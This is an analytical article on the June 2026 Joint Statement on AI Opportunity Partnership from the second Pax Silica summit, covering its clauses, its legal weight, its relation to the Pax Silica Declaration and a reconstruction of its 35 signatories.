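# The June 2026 US AI Opportunity Statement and its 35 signatories

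## Pax Silica and the summit that produced the Statement

The Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership (the Statement) is a one-page text on artificial intelligence that 35 countries and regions signed in Washington in June 2026. The signatories support regulation that favors innovation, plan to cooperate on the energy, minerals and chips that AI depends on, and want private companies to do most of the building. They signed it at the second summit of Pax Silica, a US-led grouping that aims to secure the supply chains behind AI.

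The US State Department hosted the summit on 25 and 26 June at the US Institute of Peace. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, chaired it, as Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Participation of Senior Deputy Minister AKAHORI in the second "Pax Silica Summit"* (2026). Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, also took part, and company representatives joined some sessions.

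The Statement goes by several names. Japan's ministry uses the formal title, as does *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), which counts the United States and 34 other signatories. Helberg spoke of a "declaration", and *US launches Pax Silica AI partnership* (2026), from the Indian news agency IANS, calls it the "Declaration on AI Opportunity". *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, calls it the "AI Opportunity Statement". The Pax Silica Declaration is a separate document, six months older, that governments sign to join Pax Silica.

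### The supply chain behind AI

An AI model is software, but it depends on a long physical supply chain. Mines and refineries supply critical minerals, such as gallium and the rare earths. Chip plants turn refined materials into processors, often designed by companies that own no factories. Operators install the processors in data centers, which need a lot of electricity and fast cable connections. Developers train models there, and other firms build applications on the models. Officials call the whole sequence the AI stack, and they call its chips and data centers "compute."

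A shortage at any layer of the supply chain holds up everything above it, and companies near the top often don't know what happens at the bottom. Helberg made this point in a January 2026 talk at the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank. In the talk, available on the institute's *Pax Silica* (2026) page, he explained that a chip company sends its designs to a manufacturer and gets a product back without necessarily knowing where the minerals came from. In his account, companies began to care only after China's export controls set off a crisis.

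That is the core of the American worry about China. The Australian Institute of International Affairs, in *Dissecting the "Pax" in Pax Silica and Manila's Opportunity*, puts China's share of the world's rare earths at 60 percent and quotes the State Department's view that so concentrated a market is "a tool of political coercion". A government that controls a scarce input can withhold it or flood the market with it. Helberg told the Hudson audience that "dependency is being used as a leash" and that one country, which he did not name, has long dumped commodities to sink the price whenever competitors arise. If he is right, buyers stay dependent because new mines and refineries elsewhere go bankrupt before they can offer an alternative.

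In the same talk, Helberg also insisted that Pax Silica is "not a China strategy, it's an America strategy". That is hard to take entirely at face value, since his main example of a supply shock was Chinese. Simanjuntak (2026), a fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute, reads the official language about "coercive dependencies" as heavily implying China. But the war with Iran also stopped shipping through the Strait of Hormuz for several weeks in 2026, and Helberg drew a lesson about chokepoints, cables and ports from that stoppage, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*.

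### December 2025: seven signatures

Pax Silica began with a summit in Washington on 12 December 2025. US officials presented it as a move from a narrow focus on chips to the entire AI stack, as IANS reported in *Pax Silica signals US shift from chips to full AI stack* (2025). Helberg, its architect, had taken office only in October. He had previously worked at Google, advised the head of the data company Palantir, sat on a congressional commission on the US-China relationship, and written a book on the technological contest with China.

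Seven governments signed the Pax Silica Declaration that day: the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Taiwan, the European Union, Canada and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) attended as guests. The Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates also attended, but there was confusion from the start about whether they had signed. NE Global's *U.S. launches "Pax Silica" initiative to unleash AI potential* lists both among those who inaugurated the grouping "by signing". Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information (MDDI, 2025), which had an official at the ceremony, lists only the seven.

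The *Pax Silica Declaration* is little more than a page long. Its signatories recognize that a reliable supply chain is indispensable to their economic security and that AI is reorganizing the world economy. They encourage partnerships across the "strategic stacks" of technology, which include software, frontier models, networks, chips, manufacturing, logistics, mineral refining and energy. They want to reduce "excessive dependencies" and give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology.

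The tougher passages concern trade and security, though the text does not name China. The signatories want to coordinate against overcapacity and dumping, cooperate in enforcing their own rules on sensitive technologies, and keep critical infrastructure free from "undue access, influence, or control".

The Declaration contains no deadline, sum of money, secretariat or procedure for settling disputes. Its verbs are "encourage", "seek", "endeavor" and "intend", and the signatories qualify their language on action against unfair trade practices with "as appropriate", which lets each of them judge what is appropriate. Two days after the summit, MDDI described the Declaration as "non-binding". A signatory that ignores it breaks no law and risks political consequences at most.

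Joel Scanlon, Helberg's host at the Hudson Institute, asked him what the members had signed up for. Helberg mostly described conversations about what counts as a sensitive technology, what counts as critical infrastructure, and what to do about dumping. He wanted to be sure, for instance, that the US would not discover that a foreign military controlled a partner's biggest port. He conceded that there was "still a long ways to go".

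Helberg presents this looseness as a strength, and at the June summit he called Pax Silica "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Jeffrey Bean of the think tank ORF America reports complaints that the initiative is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the US, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico, though he still thinks it the best-placed grouping of its kind. Simanjuntak points out that Malaysia, Cambodia and Indonesia did not sign the Declaration and instead made binding trade deals with the United States that cover critical minerals. She reads Singapore's signature as an easy way to stay on good terms with both Washington and Beijing.

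### From seven signatories to 26

A cheap signature helps a grouping grow, and Pax Silica grew quickly.

| Date | New signatories of the Pax Silica Declaration | Total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12 December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | 7 |
| 13–14 January 2026 | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | 9 |
| 20 February 2026 | India | 10 |
| 17 March 2026 | Sweden | 11 |
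| 16–17 April 2026 | Finland, Philippines | 13 |
| 6 May 2026 | Norway | 14 |
| 23–26 June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, European Union, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama | 24 |
| 31 July 2026 | Italy | 25 |
| 23 October 2026 | Paraguay | 26 |

Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau told the June summit that "no single nation holds every link in these technologies' supply chains." Many of the newcomers add a particular link. India has chip designers and can process minerals. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips.

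Reports of that summit differ on how many members Pax Silica had. Jewish Insider reported 22 on the first day in *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration* (2026). A day later, Helberg told IANS "we're at 24" (*AI security*, 2026).

Part of the gap arises because the counts were made on different days. On 25 June Landau named nine new signatories, five of which were still due to sign later that week. His list did not include El Salvador, which Tanner and colleagues count among ten newcomers, for a total of 24 with the earlier 14.

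The European Union probably accounts for the rest. Fourteen plus Landau's nine is 23, or 22 counting only countries. Jewish Insider does not explain its count, so this is a reconstruction. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) confirms that the Commission signed for the EU. Germany, Greece and the Netherlands signed for themselves, as Sweden and Finland had done in the spring.

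It is unclear when the Netherlands joined, but the total is 24 members either way. In January, Scanlon still referred to nine signatories and listed the Netherlands, with Taiwan, among the "other key participants". Counting the Netherlands as a member from December adds one country to the founding group and removes one from the June newcomers.

Other discrepancies are simpler. The National reports 24 members but names only 21, omitting Chile, El Salvador and Panama. Bean counts 24 countries "plus the European Union and Taiwan". His 24 countries and the EU match the total after Italy joined, but Taiwan should not be included because it endorsed the principles in June through a separate joint statement and did not sign the Declaration.

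The Statement and the Pax Silica Declaration are separate texts, and Italy signed them five weeks apart. Its envoy, Armando Varricchio, signed the Statement first, at the June summit. *America's new tech doctrine is built around trusted allies*, from the Italian outlet Decode39, distinguishes that step from joining Pax Silica. ITIF counted 25 signatories of the Declaration in August, compared with 35 for the Statement. Paraguay became the Declaration's 26th signatory in October, IANS reported in *Paraguay joins US-led AI infrastructure pact* (2026).

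### Why Helberg wanted a second text

Pax Silica had 24 members at the end of June, so at least 11 of the Statement's 35 signatories had not joined it. The Pax Silica Declaration contains nothing about how governments should regulate AI. The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* starts from the same "physical backbone" of minerals, energy and chips, but the first priority it lists is regulation.

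Helberg had been working toward this for months. In January he listed "a pro-innovation agenda on AI" among the policy aims of Pax Silica and spoke of coordinating deregulation with partners. New India Abroad also reported his slogan, "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation", and his promise to resist "burdensome regulations" that reach across borders. At the summit he told delegates that governments should look for opportunity in AI rather than see it "primarily through the lens of restriction".

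This was a statement of priorities, and he did not deny that AI carries dangers. At the summit, he described them as threats to critical infrastructure and cybersecurity and defended a "very careful, deliberate approach" to releasing the most advanced American models.

His other argument was about who should shape the international debate. No existing group of countries was "purpose-built to manage the AI economy", he told the *Financial Times*, according to Brussels Report. He wanted an American alternative to the Global Digital Compact, which UN members adopted in 2024. The summit closed ten days before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, was due to begin in Geneva on 6 July.

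Two days before the summit opened, Helberg set out the reasoning in an essay, *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*. It criticizes "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should own its computers, data and models. He writes that UN reports urge an "irreducible minimum" of AI in every country, and the UN secretariat has proposed a multibillion-dollar fund to help pay for it.

He answers that a company that copies an existing product enters a crowded market where its profit margin shrinks toward zero, while one that creates something new has no competitors for a time. He applies the same reasoning to states. If forty governments each pay for a national cloud and a national model, they will duplicate one another's work in markets too small to support it, and the technology will have advanced before they finish. He argues that a country should want "innovation sovereignty", the power to create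 what does not yet exist.

His historical example is 5G mobile networks. The United States had no major maker of the radio equipment, so American firms, he writes, bought it from allies and focused on the cloud services and software that run over the network. Pax Silica is meant to generalize that arrangement, with one partner supplying compute, another minerals, and others talent or capital. The partners share the technology, but each country keeps its own "learning loop", his term for the knowledge its firms and institutions build up by using it.

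I think the point about duplication is the strong part of the essay. Most countries could not afford to compete at the frontier, and accepting this does not require hostility to the UN. But the essay is less clear about who gains. Helberg predicts that American firms will "stand alone at the frontier" and keep "the fat margins", which is an odd thing to offer a prospective partner. Many governments also want what he advises against. In the consultations before the Geneva meeting, according to Tanner and colleagues, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first. The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States holds roughly 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15 percent.

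Helberg's June argument is also in tension with his January one. If dependence on a foreign supplier gives that supplier leverage, this applies to American models as well as Chinese minerals. Partners had seen an example earlier in June, when the US Commerce Department forced the American company Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Washington later reversed the decision, but India asked for assurances that it would not happen again, and European leaders cited it as a reason to rely less on American models, Simanjuntak reports. Helberg answers such doubts by pointing to Israel and the Emirates, which built strong technology sectors on American products and, he told the *Financial Times*, "punch far above their weight".

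When the European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration, it used different vocabulary from his, saying that this kind of international cooperation would contribute to the EU's "tech sovereignty".

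## What the Statement says, clause by clause

The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* is about 370 words long, with two opening paragraphs, three priorities and a two-sentence conclusion. The State Department published it with a list of the signatories, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Much of the Statement's wording had already appeared in a joint statement on an AI opportunity partnership that the United States and India issued in February 2026. An Indian newspaper article, Kerala Kaumudi's *Crucial joint announcement; India and the US emerging as key strategic partners* (2026), reproduces nearly all of the February text. Both statements set out three priorities in the same order, and they share long passages. American officials most likely edited the text they had agreed with India until a larger and more varied group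 could sign it. If so, the edits are a good guide to what that group would not have accepted.

### The preamble

The signatories begin by saying that they share a view of the future of innovation, and they affirm "a common commitment to the principles of trusted partnership and technological progress". The text uses the word "commitment" only here, where it applies to two principles.

They then recognize the "physical backbone" of AI and agree that AI's future should rest on "trusted collaboration, economic security, innovation, and fair competition". When the United States and India used this list in February, it ended with "free enterprise" instead. Governments that own large technology investors, such as the United Arab Emirates, probably find "fair competition" easier to accept. The phrase also hints at the American complaint about Chinese dumping, though the signatories don't say what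 should follow from it.

The Statement uses "trusted" six times, to describe partnership, collaboration, AI ecosystems, semiconductor ecosystems, connectivity and AI models, but never defines it. American officials generally use the word for suppliers that Beijing can't influence, but a government that runs its mobile network on Chinese equipment could still sign, because the Statement lets each signatory decide whom it trusts.

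### Regulation

Under the first priority, the signatories "support the adoption of policies and frameworks that advance technological innovation and promote investment". They also "aim to champion a pro-growth regulatory environment" in which people and companies can test AI, deploy it and expand its use.

The February version was much stronger because the United States and India would "pledge to adopt and mainstream" such rules, which is a promise about their own law. Supporting adoption, as the June Statement does, is closer to an attitude, which a government can hold while its parliament does nothing. The June Statement also drops the word "rapidly" and adds workers, citizens and communities to those whom regulation should help.

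The June Statement entirely omits two of February's more aggressive passages. In them, the two governments said they wanted to move "beyond the paralysis of fear" and shared the belief that a significant risk facing the free world was "the failure to lead" in AI.

Helberg described the Statement in terms closer to the February text. *India Hopeful on Continued AI Access After US Assurance* (Patel, 2026) quotes a post on X in which he wrote that the future of AI "will not be determined by who regulates first" and that the winner would be whoever builds first and builds the most capacity. MLex likewise summarized the Statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations". But the signatories never contrast growth with strict regulation. They want AI ecosystems to be "secure and trusted", and a government with a demanding AI law can argue that the law makes them so.

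### Cooperation and joint exports

The second priority covers the supply chain. The signatories "plan to deepen cooperation", including "joint R&D initiatives" on energy infrastructure, critical minerals, workers' skills and trusted semiconductor ecosystems.

Taken literally, this is a promise about research. In the February text, the United States and India would only be "exploring" joint initiatives, but research projects were just one kind, so a shared refinery would also have qualified. The June signatories dropped "exploring" and kept only the research. Perhaps nobody will insist on the literal reading, but a government that wanted to do little could cite it.

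The final sentence of the cooperation clause has no counterpart in the February text. The signatories "will also explore opportunities to jointly export our AI stack" to partner countries, and they count trusted connectivity as part of that stack. The Statement uses "will" only here, and only to say that the signatories will explore these opportunities.

It is also unclear whose stack "our AI stack" is. The United States already had its own export program. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to speed up exports of the "American AI stack". The Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore (ISAS, 2026) lists its contents as AI chips and servers, data architectures, foundation models, cybersecurity and applications for particular sectors.

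Foreign companies have had trouble joining that program, which works through consortia, groups of companies that offer a complete package to a foreign buyer. Some firms had advised the government to let trusted foreign vendors take part, but non-US entities appear to be ineligible, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026). In February, Kratsios announced a National Champions Initiative that would integrate partner countries' companies with the American stack. The Commerce Department's guidance on the export program, released in March, did not mention the initiative.

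Unless the American rules change or there is a separate scheme, a Finnish network supplier or a Korean chipmaker cannot export "jointly" in any meaningful sense, and its country is simply a customer. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, concluded in March that Pax Silica looked like the "front-end" of an effort to promote American technology.

### Private industry and the close

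The third priority takes up more than a quarter of the text. The signatories "seek to foster" an environment in which developer tools and platforms help newcomers enter the market, with the private sector supplying the creative power. They "endeavor to facilitate" flows of venture capital and research partnerships across borders. They also "intend to work together" to enable investment in data centers, expand access to compute and advance innovation in AI models and applications.

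The Statement specifies that the models include "both open and closed-source models", another addition since February. Users can download an open model and run it on their own machines, while a closed model stays on its developer's servers and customers pay to use it. The distinction matters to a government that worries about losing access, because a foreign supplier can switch off a closed model but can't easily take back an open one.

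In February, the United States and India said their purpose was to ensure that "our democracies—and our entrepreneurs—remain the architects of the future". The June Statement leaves out the democracies and keeps the entrepreneurs. The shared values named at the close also changed, from "freedom, openness, and the rule of law" to "entrepreneurship, innovation, and the rule of law". Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, all monarchies, are among the 35 signatories, which probably explains both changes.

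The table lists the main promises. The signatories do not say how to judge whether a promise has been kept, so the last column is an interpretation of what would count as keeping each one.

| Subject | Verb | What the signatories promise | What would keep the promise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI regulation | "support", "aim to champion" | Policies that help innovation and investment | A rule that makes AI easier to test or deploy, or perhaps just public backing for one |
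| Energy | "plan to" | Joint research to expand reliable energy infrastructure | Two governments pay for a shared project on power grids |
| Critical minerals | "plan to" | Joint research to produce them | A shared pilot plant that refines rare earths |
| Skills | "plan to" | Joint research to "harness skilled workforces" | A training program that several countries develop together |
| Chips | "plan to" | Joint research to speed up "trusted semiconductor ecosystems" | A shared laboratory for chip design or packaging |
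| Joint export of the AI stack | "will explore" | A search for opportunities | A feasibility study, even if no sale follows |
| Venture capital | "endeavor to" | Easier flows across borders | Lighter rules for foreign investors, or a joint fund |
| Data centers | "intend to" | Joint work to enable partnerships and investment | Faster permits or grid connections for a foreign-backed data center |
| Compute | "intend to" | Wider access | More export licenses for AI chips, or computing time for partners' researchers |
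| AI models and applications | "intend to" | Innovation in open and closed models | Almost any research grant that involves two signatories |

### Legal weight

The Statement is non-binding. Under international law, whether a text binds states depends mainly on their intent, which treaties usually show through words such as "shall" and clauses on ratification, entry into force and withdrawal. The Statement has none of these.

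Some governments add a disclaimer to texts of this kind. The U.S. State Department's *Joint Statement of the United States and Israel* (2026), issued when the two countries launched an AI partnership that January, states that it creates no legally binding rights or obligations and commits nobody to spend money. The June Statement has no such disclaimer. That doesn't make it binding, since a plan to cooperate or an intention to work together gives a court nothing to enforce.

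Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs accurately described the signing as governments "affirming their shared understanding" on innovation and cooperation. Some of the press overstated what was signed. Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) wrongly reports that the Statement "commits signatories to pro-innovation AI regulation" and wrongly calls Pax Silica a "treaty".

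### What the text leaves out

The Statement specifies no sum of money or deadline. It does not provide for a secretariat, a working group or a second meeting. It gives the signatories no membership duties and no procedure for settling disputes.

In January, Helberg said at the Hudson Institute that Washington takes a "trust but verify approach" with the countries that join Pax Silica and asks them for "very specific, pretty strict standards" and safeguards. He mentioned keeping advanced technology away from "entities of concern". The Statement contains no such standards, so a government that has to meet them must have agreed to them elsewhere.

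The Statement also doesn't mention export controls, which affect its promise on compute. The US government uses export licenses to decide which foreign buyers can have the most advanced American chips, so it can sign a text about expanding access and still keep full control over how much access anyone gets.

The Statement doesn't mention China or Pax Silica, although the United States and India had placed their cooperation "under the Pax Silica framework" in February. A government that signs it can truthfully tell Beijing that it hasn't joined anything. Nothing in the text stops a signatory from also joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the China-led body that 29 countries agreed to establish in July.

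The Statement's most surprising omission is any mention of risk. It does not refer to misuse, cyberattacks, lost jobs or the difficulty of controlling advanced systems, and comes closest with the adjectives "secure" and "trusted". But the February text had played down the danger of AI's advance, so leaving the subject out is a concession to cautious governments, because one that worries a great deal about AI can sign the new text without contradicting itself.

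### Compared with the Pax Silica Declaration

In July, IBON, a research group in the Philippines, published a harsh assessment, *Pax Silica's Cookie-Crumb Investments Will Not Feed the Philippines* (Gabriela, 2026). It describes the Statement's principles as "vague yet similar" to those of the Pax Silica Declaration. The two sets of principles are only partly similar.

| Point | The Statement | The *Pax Silica Declaration* |
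| --- | --- | --- |
| AI regulation | First priority | Absent |
| Supply chain | Joint research on energy, minerals, skills and chips | Partnerships at every layer, including logistics and advanced manufacturing |
| Access to technology | Signatories intend to expand access to compute | Signatories "endeavor" to give trusted partners access to the "full stack" |
| Private industry | Third priority, with venture capital and open models | General belief in mobilizing companies and their money |
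| Joint exports | Signatories will explore them | Absent |
| Dumping and overcapacity | Only the phrase "fair competition" | Coordination, with joint action "as appropriate" |
| Sensitive technology and critical infrastructure | Absent | Cooperation in enforcing each government's own policies |
| Dependence on particular suppliers | Absent | Signatories want to reduce "excessive dependencies" |

Half of the *Pax Silica Declaration* is defensive and deals with unfair trade, foreign influence and dependence. The Statement drops almost all of that and adds regulation, skills, venture capital and joint exports. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the Declaration uses the word "semiconductors" only once and that the founders of Pax Silica were always more concerned with AI as a whole, so a focus on chips does not explain the difference.

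Having two texts lets a government accept one half of the American agenda without the other. In his January talk at the Hudson Institute, Helberg said that Washington and the European Union "deeply diverge on software and AI-related issues" but agree on economic security, and he called the divergence the biggest impediment to progress on economic security. The EU could still sign a declaration on supply chains that did not mention regulation. Governments that welcome American investment but don't want to join a campaign against Chinese dumping could sign the Statement instead.

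A country can sign one text without signing the other. Middle East AI News reported that Bahrain's ambassador in Washington signed the Statement although Pax Silica had not formally admitted Bahrain. The article also gives Pax Silica 35 members, confusing its membership with the Statement's 35 signatories. Gabriela counts 23 Pax Silica members and 12 other countries among the signatories.

If her count is right, one of Pax Silica's 24 members as of June did not sign the Statement. The EU is the most likely one, since the European Commission mentioned only the Pax Silica Declaration when it announced its signature.

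### Does the vagueness matter?

Gabriela has a strong case that the Statement is vague. For most rows of the first table, a signatory could carry on with what it had already planned and call that cooperation. Her larger complaint is that the burden is unequal, because other governments offered ambiguous promises while the Philippines offered 1,620 hectares of land when it signed the Pax Silica Declaration.

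Her example concerns the other text, but the same point applies here. Vague wording favors whoever has the most to withhold, which in AI is usually the United States. India, for example, badly wanted assurances after the Anthropic cutoff. At the June summit S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's technology ministry, left bilateral talks with "an understanding" that the Americans would not withdraw access once they had provided it. "I think that was an assurance," he said, in remarks that Patel quotes. The Statement India signed that week does not contain this promise.

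Bean is much friendlier to Pax Silica but still finds few tangible results. He counts the Statement as one of them, which is generous. He argues that to be credible by its first anniversary in December 2026, Pax Silica needs concrete investments, contracts to buy particular minerals, construction work on specific projects or money in the US budget. He also warns that the approach will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

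The Statement touches on minerals, skills and regulation, but the signatories settled nothing about any of them. Some months before the June summit, the Atlantic Council had proposed firmer measures. It recommended that Pax Silica create a fund for refining minerals in the countries that mine them, so that those countries would keep more of the value. It also wanted an agreement to let skilled workers move between members, and common standards that would make an AI product ready for sale in several markets.

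Helberg answers that detail should come later and among fewer countries. At the Hudson Institute, he described Pax Silica's policy side as a forum where all the partners discuss common issues. The projects would be "plurilateral, not multilateral", because few countries have every capability. Singapore, for example, makes about a tenth of the world's semiconductors and runs some of the world's most sophisticated ports, so it suits work on logistics better than mining. The United States would start pilots with one or a few partners, expand what worked and "discard what doesn't". This is what he later meant by an "action platform".

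There are good reasons for the Statement to omit budgets and deadlines. Including them would have forced governments to choose projects before they knew which ones were any good. It would also have taken far longer, since many parliaments must ratify a treaty before it takes effect. The United States went from a bilateral statement with India to 35 signatures in about four months.

At the summit, Helberg also announced a Foundry School with Stanford University to train engineers and entrepreneurs, an economic security zone in Kazakhstan, and $50 million for PaxPass, an app meant to speed up shipments of AI goods, according to Jewish Insider. On 1 July the State Department invited applications for a shipping platform like this. Tanner and colleagues trace the money to a fund that Congress created under the CHIPS Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chip production.

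None of this depended on the Statement. Helberg announced the projects at the same summit where governments signed it, so the Statement can hardly have produced them. The Foundry School is meant for "Pax Silica economies", and so is the second phase of the shipping platform, which depends on the success of the pilot in Panama. A country that signed only the Statement has no obvious claim to either. Even Pax Silica membership may not be required, since Bean notes that the plans for the second phase include Indonesia, which has not joined.

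Helberg's argument therefore works better for Pax Silica than for the Statement. The Statement gives its signatories language to quote at one another. An American official who dislikes a partner's draft AI law can point to the words "pro-growth" in the text that partner signed. A partner waiting for an export license can quote "expand access to AI compute" from the same text, which the United States also signed.

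## Who the 35 signatories are

Gabriela reports that 23 of the 35 signatories had also signed the Pax Silica Declaration and 12 had not, but does not name them. Most of the press printed only the total and the few names that mattered to local readers, not the State Department's list. Government announcements, press reports and the membership of Pax Silica together give 27 names with reasonable confidence and two more that are probable. The other six are unconfirmed.

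### The list

The evidence is strongest for nine governments. The United States hosted the summit, and Helberg signed for it. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs counts Japan among the 35. *India Among 35 Nations In US-Led Push For Trusted Ai Supply Chains* (2026), a PTI news agency report in Deccan Chronicle, includes India. Middle East AI News names Bahrain, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Estonia's foreign ministry and Armenia's embassy in Washington announced their countries' signatures, and Italy's envoy signed at the summit.

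Another 18 names, including Australia, South Korea and the United Kingdom, are inferred from membership of Pax Silica. It had 24 members at the end of June, so if 23 of them signed the Statement, a list of all 24 contains only one wrong name. However, Gabriela is the only source for the figure of 23.

Ecoportal's Spanish-language article *EE. UU. publica los primeros resultados de la cumbre Pax Silica 2026* (2026) probably merges two announcements, one about the Statement and one about new Pax Silica members, so it doesn't reliably confirm the half of these names that it lists. Citing the State Department, it reports that ten new countries, from Argentina to Panama, signed the Statement. Those ten are exactly the governments that joined Pax Silica that week, and Digital Policy Alert's *European Union* timeline records ten new signatures on the Pax Silica Declaration. The article also reports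 that the text calls for better protection of trade routes against foreign adversaries, which the Statement doesn't mention.

Paraguay and Portugal probably signed the Statement. Some lists of Pax Silica members date both countries' signatures to 26 June, but that can't be right for the Pax Silica Declaration, because Pax Silica reached 24 members that week without either of them and Paraguay joined only in October. If they signed something at the June summit, it was most likely the Statement.

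In the table, "named" means a government or a news report identifies the signatory, and "inferred" means its signature follows from Gabriela's count.

| Region | Signatory of the Statement | Had it signed the Pax Silica Declaration by the end of June? | Evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| North America | United States | Yes | Named |
| Latin America | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Panama | Yes | Inferred |
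| Latin America | Paraguay | No, joined in October | Probable |
| Europe | Finland, Germany, Greece, Netherlands, Norway, Sweden, United Kingdom | Yes | Inferred |
| Europe | Italy | No, joined in July | Named |
| Europe | Estonia | No, observer | Named |
| Europe | Portugal | No | Probable |
| Middle East | Qatar, United Arab Emirates | Yes | Named |
| Middle East | Israel | Yes | Inferred |
| Middle East | Bahrain | No | Named |
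| Caucasus and Central Asia | Armenia | No | Named |
| Caucasus and Central Asia | Kazakhstan | Yes | Inferred |
| Asia and the Pacific | India, Japan | Yes | Named |
| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, Philippines, Singapore, South Korea | Yes | Inferred |
| Unknown | Six others | No | Unconfirmed |

PanARMENIAN.Net's *Armenia, U.S. sign AI cooperation statement* (2026) offers the best clue to the six missing names. It reports that the signatories were members of Pax Silica and other states "invited as observers", so the six should be governments that sent someone to the summit without having joined. Canada and Taiwan are candidates because both attended the first summit in December on similar terms. Lithuania is a weaker candidate, since its government has a copy of the Pax Silica Declaration on its website, but that shows only interest in the declaration, which is a separate text from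 the AI Opportunity Statement.

### Is the United States one of the 35?

Two reports imply that 36 governments signed. In a story Dubai Eye published as *UAE joins global AI initiative at Washington summit*, the Emirati state news agency WAM wrote that the Emirates had joined "35 other countries". Ecoportal counts 35 countries alongside the Trump administration.

The total of 35 almost certainly includes the United States. Tanner and colleagues count the United States and 34 others, and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives 35 as the total number of governments that signed. Helberg told IANS "we're at 24 and 35 countries that have signed", where 24 is the number of Pax Silica members. That 24 includes the United States, so it would be odd for him to leave it out of the 35. WAM's figure of 36 could come from mistakenly adding the word "other" to the 35, which would count the United States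 twice.

The answer affects which member of Pax Silica, if any, is missing from the Statement. If Gabriela left the United States out of her 23 because it was the host, then all 24 members signed, the 12 non-members bring the total to 36, and WAM was right. But that would require Tanner and colleagues, the Japanese ministry and Helberg all to be off by one.

The European Union probably didn't sign the Statement, since the European Commission announced only that it had signed the Pax Silica Declaration. Helberg's January remark about the deep transatlantic divergence on AI also suggests that the EU didn't sign. Only Ecoportal lists the EU as a signatory, in the same passage that confuses the two texts. The EU would have had the opportunity to sign, since the Emirati delegation held talks with it in Washington, according to Middle East AI News.

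If the EU is not a signatory, Japan's phrase "35 countries and regions" needs another explanation. The ministry does not say which signatories are regions. The phrase may only be a habit, since Japanese officials often use it when counting governments so that they can include places such as Taiwan and Hong Kong without calling them states. Bean also uses a neutral word, writing that 35 "economies" signed, and he treats Taiwan as part of the Pax Silica grouping.

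Taiwan may have signed the *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, but this is unconfirmed. The wording would have suited Taiwan, because the Statement begins "We, the undersigned" and refers to "our economies" and "our peoples", without ever calling the signatories states or governments. But Taiwan endorsed the principles of Pax Silica in a separate joint statement with the United States, which suggests that Washington preferred to deal with it separately.

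### Estonia, Armenia and Bahrain

When India joined Pax Silica in February, it signed its AI opportunity statement with the United States as a "bilateral addendum" to the Pax Silica Declaration, Gulf Today (2026) reported. By June a government could sign the AI text without signing the Pax Silica Declaration, as Estonia, Armenia and Bahrain did.

Estonia's case is the most confusing because its government used a title that matches neither text. Estonia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs announced in *Foreign Minister Tsahkna* (2026) that Estonia had become an observer in Pax Silica on 25 June and had signed the "Pax Silica Declaration on Artificial Intelligence". This must be the Statement, because an observer is by definition a government that hasn't signed the Pax Silica Declaration, and other governments account for all 25 members in ITIF's August count.

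The ministry was more specific than most about what it hoped to gain. It expects observer status to help Estonia deepen economic cooperation in technological hardware, critical minerals and energy infrastructure. The foreign minister, Margus Tsahkna, spoke of "Estonia's accession" and said the country was now "involved in shaping the decisions", which suggests a larger role than an observer has. He also said Estonia was taking the lead "together with other democratic countries", although several signatories are ruled by unelected monarchs.

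So far, Estonia has mostly gained access to meetings where it can look for projects. Its ministry announced no investment, chip purchase or joint laboratory. That access may still be a good enough reason to sign for a country of about 1.4 million people with a strong software industry and no chip plants.

Armenia presented its signature as a deal between two countries. PanARMENIAN.Net reported that its ambassador, Narek Mkrtchyan, signed with Helberg on 25 June and that the embassy described a partnership between Armenia and the United States. Where the Statement refers to an AI future that "serves our peoples", the Armenian version refers to one that serves the people of both countries. The article mentions the other signatories only in its last sentence.

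This framing makes the document look more valuable at home than it is. A small country seems to gain more over its neighbors by signing an AI partnership with Washington than by being one of 35 signatories. The Armenian summary also describes collaboration on energy, minerals, skills and chips in general terms, whereas the Statement mentions joint research. The summary leaves out the plan to explore joint exports. The gains it lists, such as more venture capital, new data centers and wider access to compute, are the Statement's own aims, and it names no company, site or sum of money for any of them.

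The source for Bahrain is Middle East AI News, an AI-assisted newsletter that confuses the Statement's signatories with Pax Silica's members. Its report on Bahrain is still credible because it names the ambassador who signed, Shaikh Abdullah bin Rashid Al Khalifa, and treats Bahrain as an exception.

The newsletter describes no particular gain for Bahrain, only benefits for the Emirates, which joined Pax Silica early and has tried to influence its rules. Bahrain probably signed to keep up with its neighbors. Qatar and the Emirates had been members since January, and signing put Bahrain's name alongside theirs without requiring it to give anything up.

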